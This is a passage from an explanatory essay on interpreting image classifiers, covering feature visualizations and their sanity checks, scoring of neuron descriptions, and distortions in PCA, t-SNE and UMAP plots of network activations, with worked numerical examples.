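The result for the layer is (v − d)/(s − d). If photographs of cats correlate at 0.5 with each other (s) and at 0.3 with photographs of other things (d), and the cat visualization correlates with cat photographs at 0.32 (v), the result is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. A result of 1 would mean that the visualization resembles the photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other. A result of 0 would mean that it resembles them no more than photographs of other things do. The check compares rows of the table of activations, so it tests a feature-space picture with a data-space measurement.

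The result was roughly 0 over the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. Some rise is inevitable, because the optimisation works directly on the class score and so must produce suitable activations just before it. Geirhos and colleagues add that earlier layers can produce similar late-layer activations in different ways.

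An anonymous reviewer asked whether the visualizations fail only because they are unlike the training images, so Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two baselines with photographs from other sources. These included NINCO, a dataset that deliberately excludes ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, NINCO photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of subject matter therefore does not explain the result, but the visualizations may be much further from the training images than NINCO is.

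A visualization that isolates the cause of a unit's activation leaves out the grass, sky and furniture that photographs of a class share, which alone would lower its similarity to them. Low similarity is also harmless in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and colours, as Geirhos and colleagues accept. Their stronger evidence comes from the middle of the network, where Olah and colleagues describe units that respond to parts of objects. A cat visualization that shows paws and ears should activate the units for those parts, but there was little sign that it did so more than any other image would.

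A picture could pass the check and still be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network trained on photographs where all cows stand on grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would pass, even though the unit does not respond to the cows. Photographs that strongly activate a unit pass automatically, because they are photographs. The check therefore favours realistic pictures, including those that hide a spurious cue by showing it together with the object. The results so far also cover only one network, one visualization method and the units of the last layer.

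### What the highest and lowest points reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, in one precise sense, a better visualization method could not solve the problem. They treat a unit as a function f that turns an image x into an activation, with all pixel values and activations between 0 and 1. A perfect visualization gives the viewer an image with the highest possible activation, an image with the lowest, and the two activations. The viewer then uses any fixed rule to predict the activation for every other image. The theorem is about the rule's largest error on any possible image.

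Without a picture, a viewer who knows the highest and lowest activations can always guess the value halfway between them, and will never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every unit f and every rule, there is another unit f′ with exactly the same visualization, for which

largest error ≥ (highest activation − lowest activation)/2

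Two units can have the same highest- and lowest-activating images but respond differently to images in between. For example, one unit might stay at 0 until fur covers half the image, then rise steadily to 1 when fur covers all of it. Another might rise from 0 to 1 by the time fur covers half the image, then stay at 1. Both give their highest activation on an image full of fur and their lowest on an image without fur. On an image that is half fur, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 1. A viewer who predicts 0.9 for this image is wrong by 0.9 about the first unit, and one who predicts 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 about both.

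The result holds for arbitrary functions, for neural networks in general, for networks that fit their training data as well as possible, and for units whose activation only rises (or only falls) as the inputs increase. A second theorem covers the easier question of whether the activation for a new image is closer to the highest or the lowest value. Again, no rule is guaranteed to answer correctly. But if the viewer knows that the activation cannot change quickly between similar images, they can sometimes answer the easier question reliably.

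Even a linear unit can be ambiguous when each input is limited to values between 0 and 1. The units x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. The ambiguity disappears if the limit is on the length of the input instead. The earlier unit with weights (3, 4) had its optimum at (0.6, 0.8) with activation 5, and anyone who knows that the unit is a weighted sum can multiply the optimum by the activation to recover the weights. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point in a remark on linear functions. However, units deep in a real network are far from linear.

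Geirhos and colleagues looked for signs that more nearly linear units are easier to interpret, using human scores that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected for 84 units. People tended to do better on units whose gradient kept nearly the same direction over the first few steps of optimisation (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the change of direction and the human score). A second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, showed no relation to the scores. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

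The theorem is compatible with the 82% that participants achieved with synthetic images. It concerns guarantees over every possible image, including static, and over every unit that a network could contain. The participants judged only ordinary photographs with very high or very low activations, for units that training had produced. Training may mostly produce units whose responses match what people expect from the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues leave this open, noting that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. The theorem does show that optimisation alone is not enough reason to trust a picture. A viewer always adds assumptions about how the unit behaves between the extremes, and those assumptions need separate evidence.

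### Using the pictures for exploration

Geirhos and colleagues still consider these pictures a useful tool for analysing what happens inside a network. They recommend using the pictures to form ideas about a unit but not to confirm those ideas, and always looking at real images as well. They advise against relying on the pictures when auditing someone else's network, because a person with access to the network can completely change its visualizations while barely changing its accuracy.

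The human experiments support using the pictures in this way. A picture that lets people choose correctly four times out of five is a decent source of ideas, which an investigator can then test. If a picture suggests that a unit detects fur, the investigator can check by comparing the unit's responses to photographs with and without fur. But the same experiments suggest that an investigator who has suitable photographs should start with those.

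None of these tests measured how often a synthetic image reveals a pattern for which no suitable photograph exists, such as a trigger absent from the dataset. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments predicted responses to ordinary photographs, and the sanity check uses ordinary photographs as its standard. An investigator who notices an odd pattern in a visualization can still paste it onto a few photographs and see whether the network's output changes, without having to trust the visualization. But the visualization may fail to show the pattern, and testing what it does show won't reveal the omission.

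### Putting a unit into words

People usually sum up a unit's strongly activating images in a phrase, such as "floppy ears", and some programs write such phrases automatically. The usual way to grade a phrase is to show people these images and ask whether it fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this test, which uses no other images, measures only recall, which the paper defines as the share of strongly activating images that fit the description.

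Their example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It is active on the dogs and the cat. The table gives scores for four descriptions of the unit. Precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the unit. Overlap is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either or both.

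| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", because someone who sees only the dogs and the cat cannot know that the unit does not respond to the bear. Precision gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only overlap picks out the right description. Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 measures by making descriptions too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed, including overlap and the ordinary correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the described thing.

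The same applies to a person looking at the nine top-activating images, which show what the unit responds to most but not where its response stops. Weakly activating images supply some of the missing information, and three participants told Borowski and colleagues that those images had been important to their decisions. In the corn example, then, knowing that a unit does not respond to corn is a small part of knowing what it does, though a poor substitute for knowing what it detects.

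The written descriptions that Colin and colleagues collected in 2026 have the same limitation. The study scored each description by using CLIP to compare it with small crops from the feature's nine top-activating images. It also measured how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed. Neither score depends on whether the description fits images that don't activate the feature, so a description could score well on both and still be too broad.

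In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how well descriptions match a unit's activations over the whole range of images. Having people check every image in the ImageNet validation set for a single description would cost about $600. They instead had two people check 90 images per description, mostly images where the activation was unusually high or the described thing was probably present, and then reweighted the answers to correct for this selection. This let them test 1,000 descriptions for $720. The descriptions came from five automatic methods, each applied to 100 units from ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer.

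The best of the five methods reached an average correlation of about 0.19 between its descriptions and the activations, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. The other four averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. The best method was also the only one designed to describe the whole range of activations. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that the others did worse because they concentrate on the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific. The comparison can't isolate this cause, because the methods also differ in other ways. For example, two rely on large language models, whose descriptions varied more in quality.

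The low figures are partly due to the test. In a trial with known labels, the raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which lowers any correlation. Each description could also name only one thing, although many units respond to several. In a separate automatic test on ResNet-50, allowing one method to combine concepts, about four per unit, raised its average correlation from 0.18 to 0.29. A correlation of 0.29 still accounts for only about 8% of the variation, so a description can fit the images that activate a unit most strongly and yet predict little of how the unit responds to other images.

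## Making a plot of the data and checking it for distortion

A data plot uses all of a layer's units at once, so making one does not require working out what any single unit responds to. Its weakness is that the program drawing it has to fit hundreds of dimensions onto a page, which preserves a few of the distances between images and distorts most of them. A gap between two groups of dots may come from the network or from the drawing program, and a viewer cannot tell which by looking.

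### From a trained network to a plot

The investigator first chooses a layer, usually the penultimate one, where the network has done most of its sorting but has not yet reduced each image to class scores. The choice affects the plot. Xu, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge*, made t-SNE plots of a digit classifier from its penultimate layer, logits and probabilities. Neighbouring dots had more similar predictions in the plot made from probabilities than in the other two.

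The next step is to choose the images. Held-out images are safer than training images, which show how the network arranges examples it has already fitted and can form clean clusters even if the network has memorised them. Xu and colleagues, for example, plotted 10,000 images not used in training. Running the chosen images through the network gives the layer's table of activations.

A reduction method then turns each row into a position on the page. Many people do this in two stages, using PCA to reduce the data to 10 to 100 dimensions and then t-SNE or UMAP to reduce it to two.

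Finally, the investigator colours the dots by predicted or true class. These methods do not use the class labels to place the dots, so the labels did not cause an island to be all one colour. Colouring by predicted class shows how the network divides up the images, rightly or wrongly. Colouring by true class helps find errors, since a lone red dot among blue ones is probably a misclassified image.

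### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points have the most variance, the average squared distance from their mean, and makes it the first axis of the plot. Each later axis is the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to the earlier axes. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) states that no other linear projection onto the same number of axes preserves more variance.

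For the four photographs in the invented table, the variance is 15.25 along the rectangle's long side (cats against cars) and 4 along its short side (grass or no grass), so the first axis accounts for 79% of the total. PCA reproduces the rectangle exactly with two axes, but with only one it puts the cat on the sofa and the cat on grass at the same point, so the plot no longer shows the difference in grass. PCA discards the directions in which the data vary least, and these could well include a cue that affects only a few images.

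PCA also works poorly when there are many groups. Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, generated 5,000 points in ten well-separated clusters, each equally far from all the others. This is possible in ten dimensions, but on a flat page at most three points can all be the same distance apart. The clusters overlapped heavily in the PCA plot, so overlap in such a plot is weak evidence that the network confuses the classes.

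### t-SNE

t-SNE, the method that van der Maaten and Hinton published in 2008, gives up on preserving distances in general and tries to keep each image close to its neighbours. For each image i, the program turns distances in the full space into neighbour probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between images i and j, and the sum runs over every image k except i. The probabilities add up to 1 and fall quickly with distance.

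The number σᵢ controls how quickly they fall. The program picks it separately for each image to match a setting called the perplexity, which is 2 to the power H, where

H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

An image with ten equally likely neighbours and no others has a perplexity of 10, so the setting is roughly the number of neighbours the user wants each image to have. To give every image about the same number, the program makes σᵢ small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. As a result, the size of an island on the plot is a poor guide to how spread out its images are in the full space.

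The program then averages the two directions, so that each pair of images has a single value, with n the number of images:

pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n

It computes a matching value for each pair of dots from their positions yᵢ and yⱼ on the page:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / (the sum of the same expression over all pairs)

This formula has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls much more slowly with distance than the exponential. Before the division, exp(−d²) reaches 0.01 at a distance of about 2.1, while 1/(1 + d²) does so at about 10. Images that are moderately far apart in the original data can therefore be very far apart in the plot. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose the heavy tail to solve what they called the crowding problem, the lack of room that made the ten clusters overlap under PCA.

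Lastly, the program moves the dots by gradient descent to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the q values match the p values:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

This measure treats the two kinds of mistake differently. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, which are close neighbours that the plot has separated, adds 0.23 to the total. A pair with the values swapped, which are distant points that the plot has placed close together, contributes −0.02, although the total over all pairs can never fall below zero. The program therefore gives much more weight to keeping neighbours together than to keeping distant points apart.

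The descent can settle in different arrangements from different starting positions. It begins with a stage called early exaggeration, which strengthens the attraction between neighbours. Coda and colleagues warn that too long a stage can create false clusters when the data are only weakly clustered.

### How UMAP differs

Haik (2025), in *A Diagnostic Framework for t-SNE and UMAP*, sets out the two methods side by side. UMAP considers only the k nearest neighbours of each image and gives every other image a similarity of zero. For a neighbour j, the similarity is

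v(j|i) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/τᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance from image i to its nearest neighbour. Subtracting it gives every image at least one neighbour with a similarity of 1, however isolated the image is. The program chooses τᵢ so that the k similarities add up to log₂ k.

UMAP combines the similarities in the two directions, a and b, using a + b − ab, so 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.9. It measures the mismatch with cross-entropy instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its minimum distance setting controls how tightly dots can pack together, and UMAP's developers treat this as a matter of appearance. Despite these differences, Coda and colleagues cite work by Böhm and others showing that stronger exaggeration in t-SNE produces plots much like UMAP's.

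### Why a gap may be an artefact

Suppose an image has two neighbours, at squared distances of 1 and 3, and 2σ² = 1. The exponentials are e⁻¹ = 0.368 and e⁻³ = 0.050, so the neighbour probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 100 to both squared distances changes the exponentials to e⁻¹⁰¹ and e⁻¹⁰³, which are the old values multiplied by e⁻¹⁰⁰. This factor cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the probabilities are still 0.88 and 0.12.

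In the first case, one neighbour is 73% farther away than the other. In the second, the distances are about 10.05 and 10.15, a difference of 1%. t-SNE cannot distinguish the two cases. Changing σ does not help, because the cancellation happens at every σ, and the perplexity is 1.44 in both cases.

Real data can have distances like these. If each image is given its own extra axis, on which it has the value √50 and all other images have the value 0, the squared distance between any two images rises by 50 + 50 = 100. Details unique to each photograph have roughly this effect.

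Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, build a theorem on this cancellation, which Lee and Verleysen had noticed earlier. They measure how clustered a dataset is by its silhouette score. For one image, let a be its average distance to the others in its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the silhouette of the dataset is the average over all images. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when the clusters barely differ. If squared distances are 1 within two classes and 3 between them, the silhouette is (√3 − 1)/√3, or 0.42. With 100 added to every squared distance, it falls to about 0.01, and t-SNE draws the same picture.

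The theorem generalises the example. For any dataset and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette is that fraction of the original's, yet t-SNE has exactly the same set of possible plots for both at every perplexity. A possible plot is an arrangement at which gradient descent can come to rest. The proof shrinks all the distances, which doesn't affect t-SNE because σ shrinks with them, and then adds a constant to their squares. As the constant comes to dominate, the silhouette moves continuously towards zero and takes every value on the way. The argument holds, and because the neighbour probabilities are identical, it also shows that runs on the two datasets follow the same path if they start from the same random positions.

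The problem persists in practice even where the exact construction fails. That construction can need almost as many dimensions as there are images, so a layer of 512 units cannot always contain a weakly clustered twin of a dataset with 2,000 images. Reducing the data with PCA first also breaks the exact equality, but Bergam and colleagues applied PCA to versions of a dataset with very different silhouette scores and still got similar plots. When they sampled two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances between points became more alike as the number of dimensions grew, but the t-SNE plot hardly changed. UMAP also produced similar islands for a set of real cells and for a twin whose points were almost equally far apart, although the islands were in different positions.

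A companion theorem shows that any two plots t-SNE can produce can come from two datasets whose squared distances are arbitrarily close. In a demonstration of this instability with 200 points that were all equally far apart, changes of at most 1% produced strikingly different plots.

### Hidden clusters and outliers

t-SNE can also hide structure that exists. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points in two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated cleanly, and added one more point at the overall mean. The two islands disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot barely changed. If many points are all at a squared distance of 1 from one another, each is at a squared distance of only about 0.5 from their mean, so the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point and takes up much of their neighbour probability. For a perplexity of 1, which is lower than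 anyone would use in practice, they prove that one added point can make a dataset with a silhouette of 0.42 indistinguishable from one with no clusters at all.

They placed that point deliberately, and an investigator is unlikely to do the same by accident. But the effect also occurs in real data. Adding 220 badly placed points to a set of 2,225 news articles halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. UMAP reacted less to a single added point, but several could still distort its clusters considerably.

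t-SNE can hide outliers by pulling their dots towards a group. It does this because the probabilities it assigns to each image's neighbours must add up to 1, even if the nearest neighbour is very far away. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those other points. They prove that for large datasets this value can't be much above 3.27 in any final t-SNE plot, whatever the data. (Their discussion gives 3.6, but the theorem and its proof give 3.266.) In their experiments, the value in the plots seldom exceeded 0.2.

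In one experiment, 50 of 5,050 financial records were fraudulent, and many of these lay far from the rest. PCA kept most of them apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary records. UMAP tended to put outliers deep inside clusters, while t-SNE usually left them at the edge. Someone inspecting a classifier therefore can't treat a lack of isolated dots in a plot as evidence that the dataset is free of strange images.

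### Tears in continuous data

Besides exaggerating gaps between real groups, a program can break one continuous group into pieces. The standard test is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet of points rolled up in three dimensions. The sheet has no gaps, but *Understanding and Improving UMAP with Geometric and Topological Priors* (2026) shows standard UMAP splitting it into several disconnected pieces. The paper attributes this more to how UMAP chooses neighbours than to how it later places the dots. The paper also proposes a replacement for UMAP, so we would expect an example where UMAP does badly, but anyone can repeat the test. *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) reports that UMAP also tends to cut thin bridges of points between clusters and to merge clusters that overlap heavily.

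Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, may have met the same problem in a network trained to decode radio signals. When they adjusted a clustering program to leave out as few samples as possible, nearly all the data fell into one large cluster. The activations seemed to vary continuously with the strength of the signal relative to noise. When they applied UMAP before clustering, they generally found more clusters, and more samples that belonged to none. They suspect that UMAP distorts the structure of the data, but the experiment does not prove this, because a clustering program can behave differently in fewer dimensions for other reasons. UMAP also did not split the data every time, since the continuous shape was visible in a two-dimensional UMAP plot.

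Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, explain both kinds of artefact by asking where a new image would land. They keep the existing dots fixed, add one row to the table and find the position on the page that best fits it. If they change that row gradually from a typical member of one class to a typical member of another, the dot can jump at some point instead of moving smoothly. Images between the two classes then end up at the edge of one island or the other, so the plot overstates the network's confidence about them. At low perplexity, many small jumps also occur within a group and break it into fragments.

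One test used 500 points drawn from two overlapping clusters. The data was already two-dimensional, so nothing had to be discarded to plot it, but t-SNE still produced fragments at a perplexity of 5 and overly tight, separate groups at 50.

Their method gives each dot two reliability scores, neither of which needs class labels. The perturbation score is how far a dot moves when its row of activations changes moderately. On features that ResNet-18 extracted from small photographs, dots with high perturbation scores tended to represent images that the classifier was unsure about but that the plot placed in a clear island. The singularity score measures sensitivity to extremely small changes and helps detect fragmentation. High singularity scores become more common as perplexity falls, and Liu and colleagues recommend a perplexity no lower than the point where the curve of these scores against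 perplexity bends sharply. Both scores depend on one image having little influence on the rest of the plot. In tests, deleting one photograph changed the arrangement by about 4%, so the assumption seems reasonable there, though it would fail for the point that Bergam and colleagues placed at the mean.

### Checks on a finished plot

The simplest check compares each image's nearest neighbours before and after the reduction. Suppose the five nearest neighbours of a cat photograph are cats 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a dog in the full space, but cats 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 on the plot. Three of the original five remain, so the overlap is 0.6. The plot's score is the average overlap across all images. With 2,000 images and 15 neighbours each, a random arrangement would score less than 0.01. Bashir, in *how to lie with embeddings*, cites a study of cell data by Chari and Pachter in which the overlap often fell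 below 0.3. That is far better than chance, but more than two thirds of the neighbours on such a plot are wrong. It also helps to check which neighbours were lost. In the example, they include the dog, the only neighbour that suggested the cat was a borderline case.

A plot can have a high overlap score and still exaggerate the gaps between clusters. Adding a constant to all squared distances leaves their order unchanged, so a weakly clustered dataset can have the same neighbours, and the same overlap score, as a strongly clustered one. To detect the exaggeration, the investigator has to look at the distances themselves, for example by computing the silhouette in the full space. Haik's toolkit, which comes from a bachelor's thesis, plots the distance between each pair of images in the full space against the distance between their dots. Pairs in the upper left of this diagram are close neighbours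 that the plot has separated, and there should be none.

Distances in the full space don't show whether a classifier can separate the classes either. The private axes in the earlier example reduce the silhouette almost to zero, but a classifier can ignore them and separate the classes as easily as before. A low silhouette means that the islands exaggerate the distances, but the classes may still be perfectly separable.

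Running the program several times with different random starts and settings helps identify tears. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows two UMAP plots of the same data on nerve fibre tracts, made with the same settings. In one, a second class appears to split a large class in two, but in the other there is no split. Someone who saw only the first plot might report two subgroups. Bashir likens rerunning the program until a plot looks interesting to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result, and recommends showing several settings and reporting how stable the pattern is. Stability is necessary but not sufficient, because exaggerated gaps can appear in every run.

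PCA is a useful comparison because it keeps outliers visible and cannot split a continuous group. But if t-SNE shows separate clusters and PCA shows overlap, either plot could be misleading. *k\* Distribution* (Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas, 2023) reports this conflict in plots of 1,280 photographs from 16 classes, made using the logits of ResNet-50. t-SNE and UMAP showed distinct clusters, while PCA and Isomap, another method that tries to preserve distances, showed the classes overlapping.

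Kotyan and colleagues settled the question without a plot, by counting neighbours in the full space. For each image, k* is the rank of the nearest neighbour from a different class. If a cat's two nearest neighbours are cats and the third is a dog, its k* is 3. The k* values of all the images in a class, each divided by the number of images in the class, make up its k* distribution. If most values are high, the class forms one solid cluster. If they are spread evenly, it overlaps with other classes at the edges. If most are low, the class is what they call fractured, made up of small groups with other classes in between.

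ResNet-50's results varied widely between classes. The table gives the average k*, as a share of the 80 images in each class, and the network's accuracy.

| Class | Average k* | Pattern | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 0.62 | Clustered | 98.75 |
| Airplane | 0.57 | Clustered | 100 |
| Car | 0.45 | Overlapped | 93.75 |
| Truck | 0.44 | Overlapped | 98.75 |
| Bicycle | 0.15 | Fractured | 97.5 |
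| Dog | 0.14 | Fractured | 95 |

A typical airplane's first non-airplane neighbour is about its 46th nearest, while a typical dog's first non-dog neighbour is about its 11th. The t-SNE plot barely showed this difference. The network still recognised dogs well, and Kotyan and colleagues stress that k* does not measure accuracy. k* also depends heavily on the choice of layer. Its average for airplanes was 0.01 in an early stage of the network, 0.27 near the end of the convolutional layers and 0.59 in the layer just before the logits.

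A class counted as "fractured" may not be split into separate groups, because a class thoroughly mixed with another would also have low values throughout. The number of classes also affects the result. On the full ImageNet validation set, 935 of 1,000 classes counted as fractured for ResNet-50, but each class has only 50 of the 50,000 images, so an outsider is likely to turn up early. The statistic also ignores absolute distances, so like the overlap score it cannot detect a gap that t-SNE has exaggerated.

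### The case for reading only neighbourhoods

Defenders of t-SNE and UMAP generally accept that these plots distort distances. They recommend using the plots to see which images are near each other, and ignoring the sizes of the clusters and the spaces between them. Coda and colleagues' example of ten equidistant clusters shows why the spaces mean little. t-SNE put a few of the clusters in the middle and the rest in a ring around them, which made some pairs look more similar than others.

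Theory partly supports this defence. Bergam and colleagues cite earlier proofs that t-SNE will show clusters as separate islands if they are sufficiently well separated in the data. But weak clusters can also produce islands, so islands alone don't show that the clusters are well separated. The constant-shift property can also help. If the amount added to every squared distance is noise, t-SNE removes it and reveals a pattern that the raw distances obscure.

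De Bodt and colleagues make a practical case for the plots as tools for exploration, which suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. They report that researchers have used such plots to find duplicated samples, wrong labels and unexpected clusters of retracted papers. They add that clustering programs attract less criticism, although they arguably distort the data more by forcing every item into a group. The review's many authors include McInnes, a creator of UMAP, so they know the methods well and have some stake in them. Their advice to test what one sees is not controversial. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), a mathematical analysis of the method, also warns against taking its plots at face value.

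*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) examined work in biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that researchers often use dimensionality reduction plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to form them, in ways that may lead to spurious readings. PCA was much more common in that work than t-SNE or UMAP, so the problem is not specific to the newer methods.

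In a 2026 paper that Bergam and colleagues cite, the same three researchers prove that any method that reduces data to a fixed small number of dimensions must misrepresent even the neighbourhoods of almost all datasets. Trained networks may produce unusually favourable data, but the defence applies to a particular plot only if its neighbour overlap is high. An investigator can also use the plot only to find photographs worth checking. After noticing an odd group of dots, they can look up each image's neighbours in the full table instead of relying on the dots' positions.

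### Plots that have to match the classifier

All the checks so far ask whether a plot preserves distances or neighbours. Someone diagnosing a classifier may care more about whether it reflects the classifier's decisions. Xu and colleagues propose four requirements for that purpose:

- dots form clusters by predicted class, and the classifier's confidence falls steadily from the centre of each cluster outwards
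- clusters that are close together represent classes that the classifier tends to confuse
- images with an unusual set of class probabilities are easy to spot
- neighbouring dots have similar class probabilities

The DarkSight method uses the full list of probabilities that the network gives each image. If a cat image gets 0.95 for "cat", then 0.03 for "dog" is unremarkable, but 0.03 for "airplane" is odd. DarkSight plots each image as a dot on a page with one region per class. A simple second classifier computes class probabilities from a dot's position, and the program adjusts the regions and the dots together until these probabilities match the network's. Two dimensions turn out to be enough for this. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the simple classifier gave the same answer as the network for 99.7% of images.

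Xu and colleagues compared DarkSight with t-SNE, trying perplexities from 2 to 80 and reporting the best result for each test. Their ratings follow.

| Plot | Confidence falls from the centre | Close clusters are confusable | Unusual predictions stand out | Neighbours have similar predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkSight | good | good | good | acceptable |
| t-SNE of probabilities | acceptable | bad | bad | good |
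| t-SNE of logits | bad | acceptable | acceptable | bad |
| t-SNE of penultimate layer | bad | bad | bad | bad |

DarkSight's inventors rated it by requirements they wrote themselves, and "good" is generous in places. They concede that DarkSight, too, sometimes separates classes that the network often confuses. Their specific examples are more persuasive than the ratings. On CIFAR-10, DarkSight drew a thin curve of dots between the "bird" and "plane" clusters. The curve included 38 images about which the network was undecided, and the probability shifted smoothly along it from one class to the other. The t-SNE plots packed the same images into a small area where the transition was hardly visible. In the t-SNE plots of the digit classifier, images the network was uncertain about were scattered throughout the clusters, so a viewer who searched only the edges would have missed many.

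DarkSight achieves this by using only the network's final probabilities. Two images with the same probabilities belong at the same point on the plot, however differently the hidden layers represent them. If the network assigns the same probabilities to a cat on a sofa and a cat on grass, a DarkSight plot cannot show that the hidden layers represent the grass, whereas a plot of the penultimate layer might.

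## What each kind of picture cannot show

Even a data plot that preserved every distance, with none of t-SNE's false gaps, would leave out some information, as would a neuron picture that described its unit exactly. Better drawing cannot fix these omissions because they result from what each picture represents. A layer small enough to work out by hand shows the main cases.

### Turning the axes

Suppose a linear layer has two units, with activations x and y. The table gives their values for three images of class A and three of class B. The columns u and v belong to a second network.

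| Image | x | y | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| A2 | 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| A3 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| B1 | 0 | 2 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| B2 | 1 | 3 | −1.41 | 2.83 |
| B3 | 2 | 4 | −1.41 | 4.24 |

In the first network, the next layer computes the margin x − y and outputs "A" if it is positive. The margin is 2 for every A image and −2 for every B image, so the network classifies all six images correctly. No threshold on a single unit can do this, because A1 and B3 both have x = 2, and A3 and B1 both have y = 2. A data plot shows the separation at once, because each image is 1.41 from a neighbour of its own class and at least 2.83 from every image of the other class.

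The second network turns the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (x − y)/√2, v = (x + y)/√2

Its next layer undoes the rotation by computing the margin as √2·u. The two networks give the same output for every image, and the rotation leaves all distances unchanged, as it did for the four photographs. But one unit now separates the classes perfectly, while the other takes the same three values in both classes and carries no information about them.

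These two networks look the same in a data plot but would look quite different in neuron pictures. Each picture of the first network would mix what distinguishes the classes with what they share, while one picture of the second would show only the difference. A report that a network has a unit for class A therefore describes the network's axes, which may have little to do with how well it classifies.

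Inspecting units one at a time can also miss a real difference between two networks. Suppose the A images were at (2,2), (3,1) and (4,0), and the B images at (0,4), (1,3) and (2,2). Each unit takes the same values on each class as in the first network. But one A image and one B image now have identical representations, so no later layer can distinguish them. A data plot would show this overlap, with both dots at (2,2).

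### A unit that no image activates

Now add a third unit, s, to the first network. It is 0 on all six images, and the next layer gives it a weight of 10 towards class B:

margin = x − y − 10s

Because s is the same for every image, it adds nothing to any distance, so the data plots don't change. The accuracy doesn't change either. But raising s to 1 moves a class A image from a margin of 2 to −8, and the network confidently classifies it as B.

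The top-activating images don't show what s responds to, because its activation is zero on all six. Removing the unit and rerunning the images has no effect. A synthetic image can reveal what s responds to, because the search for one isn't limited to images in the dataset. Someone looking for a trojan without an image of its trigger is in the same position. Reading the weights would reveal the weight of 10, but not what kind of image makes it affect the output.

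If s is the output of max(0, z), its gradient is zero wherever the unit is off, so the investigator has to follow the gradient of z instead. Even a successful picture doesn't show whether a camera will ever capture anything like it. An inactive unit with a large weight may therefore be a planted fault or harmless.

### Are a real network's axes special?

The choice of axes was free in the example because the layer was linear. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued that the axes of real networks are not special either. For a digit classifier and AlexNet, they compared the held-out images that scored highest on single units with those that scored highest on random combinations of units. In both cases, the images in a set seemed to share visible properties, such as a rounded stroke in a particular place. The researchers concluded that the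 space as a whole, not the individual units, holds the meaning, though they judged the images by eye.

To measure this, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017, *Network Dissection*) gathered images in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to each of more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each channel, they marked where its activation was in the top 0.5% and measured how well these areas overlapped with each concept. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was above 0.04. They then counted the distinct concepts detected by the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places.

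A random rotation of the layer cut that count by 80%, and smaller rotations cut it by less. The classifier was no worse, because the next layer can undo the rotation, as in the worked example. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, reports a significant drop in both networks it tested. An overlap of 0.04 is a lenient standard, and the count ignores any concept that nobody labelled, but the same rules applied before and after the rotation. I think the two results are compatible, because images far out in any direction probably resemble one another, whether or not the resemblance matches a named concept.

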